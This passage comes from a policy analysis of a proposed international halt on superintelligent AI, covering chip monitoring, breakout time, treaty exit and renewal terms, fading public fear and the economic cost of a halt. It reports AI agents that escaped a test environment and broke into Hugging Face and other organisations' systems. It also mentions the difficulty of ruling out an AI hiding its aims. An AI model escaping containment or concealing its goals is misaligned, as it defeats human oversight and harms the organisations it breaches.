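A summary of *The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful, claiming that an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would stand apart from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government project, but today's frontier developers sell their models to millions of customers and train new ones on the same kinds of chips. A better reason for hope is the tamper-resistant monitoring that Scher and colleagues want to build into chips, which could do for a data center what the sensor did for the missile factory. If it worked, the trade-off could ease over the decades, although there would also be more secrets for inspectors to see if armies came to depend more on AI.

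### Breakout time

Detecting a violation is useful only if other states still have time to stop it. *Breakout time* is how long a state that stops complying needs to obtain the forbidden capability. The threat of retaliation can deter cheating if breakout time is longer than the other states need to notice the violation, agree on a response and carry it out. If it is shorter, the violator could obtain the capability before the others act, and might never be punished.

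The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI, though this shortens the breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned AI chips and the factories that supply them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Under their draft, the chips would keep running in monitored facilities, so a government that expelled the inspectors could use the chips for a banned training run almost immediately.

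Progress in algorithms would shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If, for illustration, a dangerous system took 10^27 FLOP to train today, a state with 100,000 H100 chips running at about half their peak speed would need between seven and eight months to train it. After three years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, the state would need nine days.

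The same rate of progress would undermine the treaty's thresholds. The draft sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and models that use less than 10^22 would require neither approval nor monitoring. In a little over four years, developers could match a model that once needed 10^24 FLOP with less than 10^22. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of improvement.

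The draft's restrictions on research would slow this progress, but they might not be enough if some banned research continued. If training needs fell by a factor of just 1.1 each year, the run of seven to eight months would take about three weeks by the end of a twenty-five-year halt. A growing stock of chips would shorten the run further, since doubling the number of chips would roughly halve the time. Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

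Breakout would take longer than training alone, because a state would also need data, engineers and perhaps many failed attempts. After decades of a halt, the people who had built frontier systems would be retired. This would slow a cheating state, but also any rival that tried to retaliate by restarting its own program, so other states might have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, unless the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. By then, the remaining breakout time might be very short.

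## Exit clauses, expiry dates and renewal

A government that no longer wants a halt can cheat, or it can leave in whatever way the treaty allows. Negotiators set the terms for leaving before anyone signs, and those terms affect which governments join as well as which ones stay.

### Easy exit and hard exit

A government that is unsure how a treaty will turn out risks less by joining if it can leave later. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) starts from earlier theories that a right to withdraw can help treaties whose members are tempted to free-ride, especially if withdrawal requires long notice. Long notice gives the other members time to respond, which makes it harder to leave for a quick advantage.

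The drawback is that every other country can leave too. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a model of economic agreements in which deeper cooperation affects the chance that a country will leave. In the model, the possibility of exit makes it sensible for countries to cooperate less at the start, but never so little that no country would ever want to leave. If that holds for arms control, any halt strict enough to be useful would carry some risk that a country would leave.

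If exit were hard, some states would refuse to join, and some that joined might cheat because they could not leave lawfully. But easy exit does not always prevent cheating. Russia could have left the INF Treaty lawfully and apparently cheated instead.

States can also bargain over exit terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* analyzes them as one of the concessions states can make to reach agreement with a rising power. A country that expects to be stronger in fifteen years may sign only if it can renegotiate then.

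### What treaties usually provide

*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, a chapter in Koremenos (2016), finds that 70% of a random sample of international agreements have withdrawal provisions. Only 13 agreements, about 6% of the sample, have no withdrawal provision, no time limit and no escape clause (a term that excuses a member from its obligations in certain circumstances). Another chapter of the same book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration, as do over 80% of economic agreements.

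Exit terms vary widely. Huikuri (2023) gives three examples. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but could not leave the Paris climate agreement in its first three years. A country that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep applying it to existing investments for twenty years.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied the withdrawal terms of 86 agreements. According to Finke, a four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile of that group, so most of the agreements require longer notice. The Vienna Convention's default is twelve months, but more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's later sample depart from it, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016). Arms control treaties tend to require shorter notice. The period is three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and New START, and six months in the ABM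 and INF treaties.

### Two designs for a halt

The MIRI draft and Finke's 2026 proposal make nearly opposite choices:

| | MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| If members cannot agree on what comes next | The halt continues | The halt ends |
| Notice of withdrawal | Twelve months | Four months |
| What a leaver must give up | Large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Nothing specified |

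Both let a state leave if extraordinary events justify it. The MIRI draft has a supreme-interests clause for this, like the one in the ABM Treaty, and each state decides for itself whether events meet the standard.

During the twelve months, the MIRI article requires the departing state to help the others certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. It must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody that the Executive Council approves, or disable them permanently. Even after leaving, it could face "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that it was working toward ASI. These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues say that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in past treaties, and justify them by the risk that one departure would set off a race.

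This exit would suit a government that was tired of inspections and had no interest in building frontier AI. A government that wanted to build ASI would do better to ignore the article, expel the inspectors and keep its chips, because exiting this way would leave it with less hardware than it had as a member. The United States or China would also have a veto on the Executive Council, which is supposed to approve where its chips go.

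Scher and colleagues list stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could move key data centers to third countries, where others could seize them. Any of these would make leaving much harder, but would also make joining harder, since an American president would have to explain why China could shut down American data centers.

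### Finke's conditions for relaxing a halt

Finke looked at eight treaties or groups of treaties and found that none specifies conditions under which it would end because it had done its job. They mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early. He therefore proposes four criteria for judging a condition that would relax a halt:

- *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying to meet it as cheaply as they can.
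- *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He ranks them in that order, on the assumption that governments take AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. His ratings are qualitative judgments:

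| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

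Progress in safety and preparedness is the only condition for relaxing the halt that rates high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to define how much progress is enough. One test would be to pay people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output, and relax the halt if they failed. In an open challenge that Finke describes, several testers beat the system on all ten test cases within five days. Passing such a test would also show little about whether an AI system was hiding its aims.

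Finke proposes postponing the definition. A new organization would spend the five years working out the conditions, and the members would then have to accept them. The proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states agreed to do research before they agreed to cut emissions. Unlike the convention, it would impose limits from the first day and leave only the rules for relaxing them until later. If the members accepted the conditions, the limit on training would rise in steps as AI developers and governments met those conditions. If the members did not accept them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

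The four months' notice is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data center is twelve months, and the fastest build of any frontier facility so far took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data center was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no such outside state existed.

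The number depends on where the limit is set. Finke assumes a limit about as large as one American data center's share of a current frontier run. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed could reach it in a little over three weeks, in a far smaller building. By the same reasoning, the notice period would have to be very short. The MIRI draft lets members stop the outsider's project instead of leaving the agreement to outrun it.

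### Preparing for the end date

Finke acknowledges a serious objection to fixed terms. If AI companies expected a halt to end on a known date, they could spend the last years preparing to race by stockpiling data and designing new systems. Restrictions on such preparation would make the agreement harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to press governments not to renew.

No member could end the Washington Naval Treaty before 31 December 1936, and ending it then required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, almost too late to end the treaty on that date. Its navy had already begun designing the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, and construction began ten months after the treaty ended.

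Repeated renewal is also a hard way to reach twenty-five years. A halt with five-year terms would need four renewals. If each had a 90% chance of success, the halt would have a 66% chance of lasting that long. For a 90% chance overall, each renewal would need about a 97% chance. Finke instead aims for a halt that is replaced by agreed conditions within five to seven years. Those conditions could keep the limits in place for decades if safety research went badly, but only if every necessary member had accepted them in advance.

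### The NPT's trial period

The history of the NPT is the best argument for starting with a fixed term. American and Soviet negotiators wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons forever under an untested treaty. They compromised on a term of twenty-five years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

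By the time members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995 to decide whether to extend it, most had grown used to the treaty and depended on it to restrain their neighbors. Canada had gathered more than a hundred co-sponsors for an indefinite extension, a clear majority, and the conference adopted it without a vote on 11 May. In return, the nuclear powers promised to complete a test ban by 1996 and pursue further cuts in their arsenals. The conference also called for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

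When members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely in 1995, they also called for a nuclear test ban and a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has never taken effect and the zone does not exist. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up their main source of leverage by agreeing to the extension, because they can no longer threaten not to renew the treaty. The extension made the NPT more secure legally, but left many members with a lasting grievance.

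Like the NPT, a halt on AI could start with a fixed term to attract doubtful states, but its renewal would be less secure. A majority could extend the NPT for everyone because most members were giving up weapons they had no plans to build. If the United States or China wanted to end a halt on AI, a majority of smaller states could not keep it in.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea first announced that it was leaving the NPT in March 1993, after inspectors asked to visit sites it had not declared. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the three months' notice ran out. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. It expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving at once, because only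 one day of the original notice remained.

Many governments rejected this argument, and Finke notes that the United States still regards North Korea as violating the treaty. The dispute made little practical difference. The Security Council took no action over the withdrawal in 2003, and imposed broad sanctions in Resolution 1718 only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. North Korea carried out five more tests, and by independent estimates it now has about fifty warheads.

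Koremenos (2014) points out that the NPT has no formal provisions for punishment and argues that states may leave such terms out on purpose. Punishment therefore depended on what the major powers wanted, which changed over time. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, while it was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine.

Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty, but concede that the sanctions failed to stop North Korea. The precedent is weaker still for an AI halt, because North Korea was poor and isolated, whereas the United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions. The MIRI article would at least make the consequences of leaving clear beforehand. It does not prevent a state from suspending its notice of withdrawal and later resuming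 it where it left off, as North Korea did, but an added sentence requiring the notice period to start again after any suspension would.

### New START runs out

New START had a term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. In 2020 the Trump administration refused a simple extension because it wanted a wider deal. Joe Biden took office in January 2021 with sixteen days left, and the two governments completed a five-year extension two days before the treaty was due to expire. The United States did not need another Senate vote because the treaty already provided for the extension.

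New START could be extended only once. Keeping its limits legally binding after that extension ended would have required a new agreement, when Russia had suspended its participation and was fighting in Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, and Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep the limits. Trump called for a better treaty instead of prolonging the old one, but none has followed.

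New START expired without any government having to announce its withdrawal, cite extraordinary events or wait out a notice period. Finke's halt could end the same way, and the two-year extension would help only if relations improved in time. An indefinite treaty would at least force a government to announce that it was leaving. But Russia had stopped carrying out New START three years before it expired, so an unlimited term would probably have kept the treaty legally in force without restoring inspections.

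### The fear that a halt would never end

Some critics worry instead that a pause could become permanent. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, argued this in 2023. He estimated a 10–50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date.

Barnett expects governments to extend even a temporary pause by default, and gives the example of Germany, which shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and ended up closing all its reactors. If developers had to prove that a new system was safe, they might fail for decades, because nobody knows how to rule out that an AI is hiding its intentions. Lifting a pause could also look more dangerous the longer it had lasted, since developers would suddenly be able to use all the computing power that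 had built up.

The losses could be great if he is right, including medical treatments that arrive too late for people now alive. He also thinks sustaining a halt for more than a few decades might take a global police state, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let almost anyone carry out dangerous training. After a few centuries of such a regime, people might come to see the lack of progress as natural.

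One reply is that governments would abandon a halt rather than accept that much surveillance, so it would probably collapse long before it became permanent. Arms control history gives this some support. Barnett counts the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium among the pauses that became lasting bans, but the Soviet Union resumed testing after less than three years. Germany's decision is also weak evidence about rival powers, because Germany could make it alone and buy energy elsewhere.

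Others reply that governments could lift a halt in part, permitting particular kinds of AI as researchers showed them to be safe and keeping the ban on the rest. Some supporters would be content for that remaining ban to last forever, which Barnett would presumably see as confirming his fear.

### Whether the MIRI plan has an exit path

MIRI does not want a permanent halt. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment research field with a years-long record of success, an established consensus that its methods would work on ASI, and strong controls on misuse. After the treaty takes effect, the last two steps of their plan are to work on the problems that stand in the way of safe ASI, and then to build ASI using the solutions.

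Supporters of a controlled slowdown, like the one in the AI Futures plan, object that this sets a goal without saying how to reach it. They want researchers to study the most capable AI systems that people can still control, and use them to speed up safety research. A ban on training such systems could delay the progress that would allow the ban to end. Some of these supporters have also run war games of long halts, in which the agreement often broke down, so they would rather use the available time quickly.

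Defenders of the MIRI plan answer that its governing body could change the rules whenever someone made a convincing case, for example by approving more computing power for a particular safety experiment. They think a detailed exit plan written now would be guesswork, and that people who know more should decide later. The critics respond that once the body started approving more capable systems, the halt would become the slowdown they already support.

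The Executive Council can legally end the halt by amending the agreement, but the plan has no procedure for deciding that the conditions have been met. Since the Council works by consensus, either the United States or China could block the end of the halt, and whichever expected to lose a renewed race would have a reason to do so. The consensus rule would protect the limits from short-term pressure to weaken them, as Scher and colleagues argue. But a government that believed ASI had become safe, and could not persuade its rival, would have no lawful way to build it, because withdrawing under the treaty would mean losing its chips.

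## Changing perceptions of danger

Whether a government wants to leave a halt depends on how dangerous it thinks ASI is and how much it trusts its rivals. Both can change while the treaty stays the same. A government could come to fear AI less because nothing terrible has happened, or trust a rival less because of events unrelated to AI.

### Why a working halt would look unnecessary

If a halt prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster. After ten years without one, supporters would say the halt had worked and opponents would say there had never been any danger, and the absence of a disaster would fit both accounts equally well.

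The year 2000 computer problem caused a similar dispute. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared they would fail when 99 became 00. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little failed, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. The engineers replied that the repairs had worked. But countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which gave the skeptics some support.

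Quiet years under a halt should barely change anyone's mind about ASI, because if nobody is building it, nothing will happen whether it is dangerous or not. Voters may not reason this way. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that ASI would be catastrophic, and wrongly assumes that a real danger would have a 5% chance of showing itself each year. After *t* quiet years, the belief falls to

0.2 × 0.95^t / (0.2 × 0.95^t + 0.8)

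The estimated chance of disaster falls to about 13% after ten years and 6.5% after twenty-five. In the earlier example of a government tempted to cheat, building became attractive once that estimate fell below about 14%. A government that made this mistake would reach that threshold in a little over eight years.

### How long communities remember floods

Researchers can measure how quickly people forget the danger of floods, because fear of floods affects where people choose to live and whether they buy insurance. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) measured how high 1,293 Czech towns and villages stood above the nearest river or stream. These settlements were founded in the decades around seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845. In the 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground than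 before, but in the next 25 years they went back to about the old height. The paper concludes that flood memory depends on living witnesses, and that a community needs a reminder about once a generation.

Fanta and colleagues acknowledge that the settlers may have remembered the flood and decided that living near water was worth the risk. The move uphill was also larger in the control region than in the river basin under study, perhaps because the same floods hit much of Central Europe. But if the settlers did remember, that is no more encouraging for a halt, because it would mean that a benefit people want every day can outweigh a danger they know about only from their grandparents.

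Americans seem to lose interest sooner. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used 18 years of federal flood insurance records. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with a policy rose by up to 9%, then declined until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. Premiums did not depend on whether a home had flooded, and a new flood added little information about homeowners' risk because most communities already had decades of flood records. When another flood hit, coverage rose and fell in the same way.

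Some of the decline may be due to people moving. Coverage fell back faster in growing communities, where more residents had arrived after the flood. A country under a halt would also gain residents who had not lived through the original scare, mostly because they were born after it.

*The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, a modeling study of floods in Dresden, separates awareness of the risk from preparedness for it. Awareness halves in about 17 years and preparedness in 34.5, so 36% of the initial awareness and 61% of the preparedness would remain after 25 years. Earlier research found that awareness halves in 7 to 10 years, which would leave only 8–18% after 25 years. Data from one German city can't show how fast fear of AI would fade, but the slower decline in preparedness suggests that people may keep up precautions for some time after they stop worrying.

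### Nuclear war and vaccines

Rivers flood regardless of what people believe about them, so floods are a weaker comparison for AI than nuclear war or infectious diseases, where people's precautions can prevent the harm.

Fear of nuclear war fell quickly after the first treaties. The historian Paul Boyer reports in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964, and it soon disappeared from the survey results. Yet the American and Soviet stockpiles more than doubled in those five years. Boyer thinks the Limited Test Ban Treaty helped create an illusion that the risk had shrunk, partly because it moved tests underground, out of sight. He also points to the Vietnam War, which drew activists' attention away. The polls asked which problem was most urgent, so some people may have feared nuclear war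 as much as ever but become more worried about something else.

Fear of nuclear war later returned. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, as relations between the superpowers worsened. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, about half of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters they were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons. Many of them were too young to remember the Cold War. So a new generation can come to fear an old danger, but it may take a crisis. A crisis between rivals would be a bad time to rely on a halt.

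Once a danger is out of sight, a small scare can be enough to make people abandon a precaution, as happened with vaccination in Japan. In 1974 nearly 80% of Japanese children were vaccinated against whooping cough, and the country recorded 393 cases and no deaths. That winter two infants died soon after their shots. Parents turned against the vaccine, and by 1976 only about 10% of infants were getting it. In 1979 Japan had more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. Complacency was not the only cause, but it is hard to imagine so many parents refusing the vaccine if they had regularly seen children die of the disease.

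Disease outbreaks can also increase vaccination. Emily Oster's *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* (2018) compared whooping cough outbreaks with vaccination rates in American counties. A large outbreak reduced the share of unvaccinated children entering kindergarten by up to 28%. As with flood insurance, the response did not match any change in future risk. An AI halt could not safely depend on disasters to remind people of the danger if, as MIRI believes, the first major one might leave no chance to respond.

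### Voters who were children when it began

If voters were spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80, then twenty-five years into a halt, 40% of them (25 of the 62 years) would have been children or unborn when it began, including about 11% who had not been born. After thirty years, the 40% would rise to 48%. The real age structure of American adults today gives a similar figure for twenty-five years, a little over 40%, though young adults vote less often and would make up a smaller share of those who voted.

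These voters would have formed their political views around other events. In 1985 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked 1,410 Americans which national or world events of the past fifty years seemed especially important. Respondents tended to name events from their own teens and early twenties. Someone who turned eighteen in 2045 would have learned about the AI scares of the 2020s at school, if at all.

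Younger people would not necessarily care less about the danger. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 70% of Americans under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Those young adults will be in their forties and fifties in 2052, when many of them will be running governments and companies, but one poll is not enough to tell whether they will still hold this view.

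### What Americans think about AI now

A halt would start with considerable public sympathy in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of all adults in the same AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Compared with Democrats, Republicans were less worried about the pace and cared more about competing with other countries.

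A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When asked which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the world.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for a halt is higher when the question is about superintelligence. A 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Neither poll asked people whether they would accept the drawbacks of a twenty-five-year halt.

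The incidents of 2026 changed public opinion little. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other agents broke into the systems of companies, research institutions and government agencies. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change that could be chance in polls of this size. Some of the effect may have come before the August poll, but opinion had limited room to shift because many people already wanted to slow down. In August 2023, 72% of voters in a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted slower development and 8% wanted it faster, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

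### Warnings from the AI still in use

Some of the models still in use during a halt would presumably keep making harmful mistakes and helping criminals, which would remind voters that AI can be dangerous. Flood insurance suggests that even minor reminders can help. Gallagher found that uninsured homeowners who had not been flooded, but shared a television market with a flooded community, bought policies at about a third of the rate of people in the flooded places.

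Over time, though, the warnings would probably weaken. Companies would learn to contain systems that no longer changed much, and users would get used to whatever went wrong. People who had worked with the same kind of AI for twenty years without a catastrophe might take this as evidence that ASI would be safe too, although they could infer very little from it about a system smarter than they are.

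Near misses can also reassure people. The management researchers Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin gave people hypothetical decisions about hurricanes and found that those who knew a house had escaped damage in earlier storms were less willing to pay for protection. In later experiments, describing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. People could remember the break-in at Hugging Face as the moment AI agents escaped or as an escape that engineers dealt with.

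Today's polls also measure people's reaction to AI that keeps getting more capable. AI use has grown enormously since 2023 and most Americans still want a slowdown, so familiarity alone has not made them comfortable. But a halt would end the rapid progress that many of them object to, and voters in 2045 might well wonder why people had been so worried.

### How precautions can outlast fear

Institutions can keep people taking a precaution they no longer think about. Every American state requires children to be vaccinated before they start school. Through the 2010s about 95% of kindergartners were vaccinated against measles, although hardly any of their parents had seen the disease. Coverage has since slipped below 93%, and in 2025 the country had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most in over thirty years.

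The Netherlands has done better with floods. After a sea flood killed 1,836 people there in 1953, parliament committed the country to a huge program of dams and dikes. Dutch law now sets safety standards for flood defenses and requires regular inspections, so maintenance does not depend on anyone's memory of 1953. The Dutch have had reminders, though, such as in 1995, when high rivers forced about 250,000 people to evacuate.

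Education can work too, if it gives people something to practice. In Kamaishi, a Japanese coastal city, schools had drilled children for years to run to high ground after an earthquake. The 2011 tsunami killed about a thousand residents, but nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived.

Memorials may help people remember, but it is less clear that they change what people do. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies sixteen flood events and finds that only one stayed in public memory. This may be because towns marked its height on prominent buildings. Yet Fanta and colleagues include a flood of 1342 among their seven floods, and they conclude that written records had little influence on where ordinary people built.

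Following these examples, inspectors enforcing a halt could publish each attempted violation, and laboratories could regularly demonstrate what existing AI does when it escapes control. But the danger would be less visible than the water behind a dike, because it would come from a machine that nobody had built. Officials would also have to keep explaining the danger without exaggerating it, since a few false alarms could discredit them.

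### Leaving the landmine ban

The five states that withdrew from the Ottawa Convention did so for a different reason. They had grown more afraid of Russia, which has never joined, and none of them argued that antipersonnel mines had become less harmful.

Four of the five joined or agreed to join when a Russian invasion seemed remote, and Finland, the most cautious, waited until 2012. Finland and Poland then each destroyed more than a million mines. Finland finished in August 2015, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, and Poland finished in April 2016, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Poland*. Russia had seized Crimea by then. The governments did not decide to leave until three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

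On 18 March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal together. In their joint statement, published by Poland's Ministry of National Defence as *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), they said that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they ratified the convention, and that their forces needed the freedom to use new weapons. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The formal steps followed over the next eleven months:

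| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In its notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Finland* (2025), Finland said it had to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare". Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said Poland could not stay in the convention once one of its neighbors had begun invading others (Polskie Radio's *Poland quits Ottawa Convention, cites Russian threat* (2026)). The day before Poland's exit took effect, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged (Reuters' *Poland can mine border within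 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026)).

Casualties from mines and other explosive remnants were rising as these states left the convention. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the third yearly increase in a row, according to *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report published by Boursorama. Where the victims' status or age was known, 84% were civilians and half were children. Finland says it is still committed to the convention's humanitarian aims. A state can therefore decide that it needs a weapon while still believing that the weapon is terrible.

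One of the convention's safeguards may have encouraged states to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. A government that feared an invasion therefore had reason to leave while it was still at peace. Ukraine had not left in peacetime, and in July 2025 it tried to suspend the treaty instead. The other members rejected this because the convention does not allow suspension, but they could do little about it. Abramson reports that they responded to the five withdrawals by expressing "regret".

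Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the convention, which diplomats adopted in Oslo. Lebanon joined in 2026, during a conflict. About 162 states remain members.

A halt on AI would be vulnerable to similar changes in how countries see each other. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China rose from 47% in 2017 to 83% in 2023. A war over Taiwan could shift opinion more than that in a few weeks. A government that came to see its rival as an enemy might doubt the rival's compliance even if inspectors had found nothing new, and that doubt alone can be enough to start a race.

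Fear of an enemy would not lead to ASI as directly as it led to mines. Poland's own mines put it in little danger, whereas the danger of ASI to its builders would still be a reason to hold back. But leaders would have to remember that danger during a crisis, perhaps twenty years after AI last frightened anyone.

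## The growing economic cost of waiting

The economic cost of a halt would grow even if fear of ASI never faded. Each year without better AI could leave output a little further below where it would otherwise have been.

### How a small loss compounds

Suppose a halt lowers annual growth by a fraction *x*. After *t* years, output without the halt would be higher by a factor of about (1 + *x*)^*t*:

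| Growth lost each year | Extra output without the halt after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| 1 percentage point | 5% | 10% | 28% |
| 3 percentage points | 16% | 34% | 109% |

At 3 points a year, the economy under a halt would end up less than half as large as it could have been.

A government that left the halt after twenty-five years could not recover the output it had already lost. If leaving only raised growth from then on, it would be no more tempting in year 25 than in year 1. But unused computing power would probably have built up, as Barnett warns, and a country that used it might, in a few years, close much of the gap between the size of its economy and what it would have been without the halt. In that case the reward for leaving would grow along with the loss.

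### What economists expect from AI

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites two well-known estimates of how much AI could raise GDP. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects it to raise American GDP by a total of 0.93% to 1.56% over ten years. Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread adoption could raise global GDP by 7% over a similar period. If the gains continued at those rates for twenty-five years, they would total about 3% for America and 18% for the world.

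Acemoglu estimates that AI will profitably affect about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, and extra investment makes the effect on GDP somewhat larger. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into the same formula and got a median gain of about 0.7 percentage points every year, roughly ten times as much. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many tasks AI can do and how much money it saves.

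*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calls existing estimates generally conservative because they rely on historical figures in which AI counts mostly as one more kind of information technology. AI that could do research might have a much larger effect, since it could speed up other discoveries. In several of the models that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews, though, the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the whole economy. For example, a laboratory that designs drugs a hundred times faster still has to wait for clinical trials. In another of these models, growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

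### What existing AI would still deliver

The cautious estimates mostly measure gains that would still be possible under a halt. Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs were writing about businesses adopting AI of roughly the kind that already exists, which people could keep using. The world would lose only the additional gains from better systems.

Suppose that AI without a halt would add 1 percentage point to growth every year, and that existing AI under a halt would add 7% to output over the first ten years and nothing after that. After ten years, output would be only about 3% higher without a halt than with one, but after twenty-five years it would be 20% higher. If AI without a halt added 3 points a year, the gaps would be 26% and 96%. A halt could therefore look cheap in its first decade, while businesses were still learning to use the AI they had, and become expensive later. If businesses took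 thirty years to adopt that AI, as many did with electricity, the halt would become expensive later still.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

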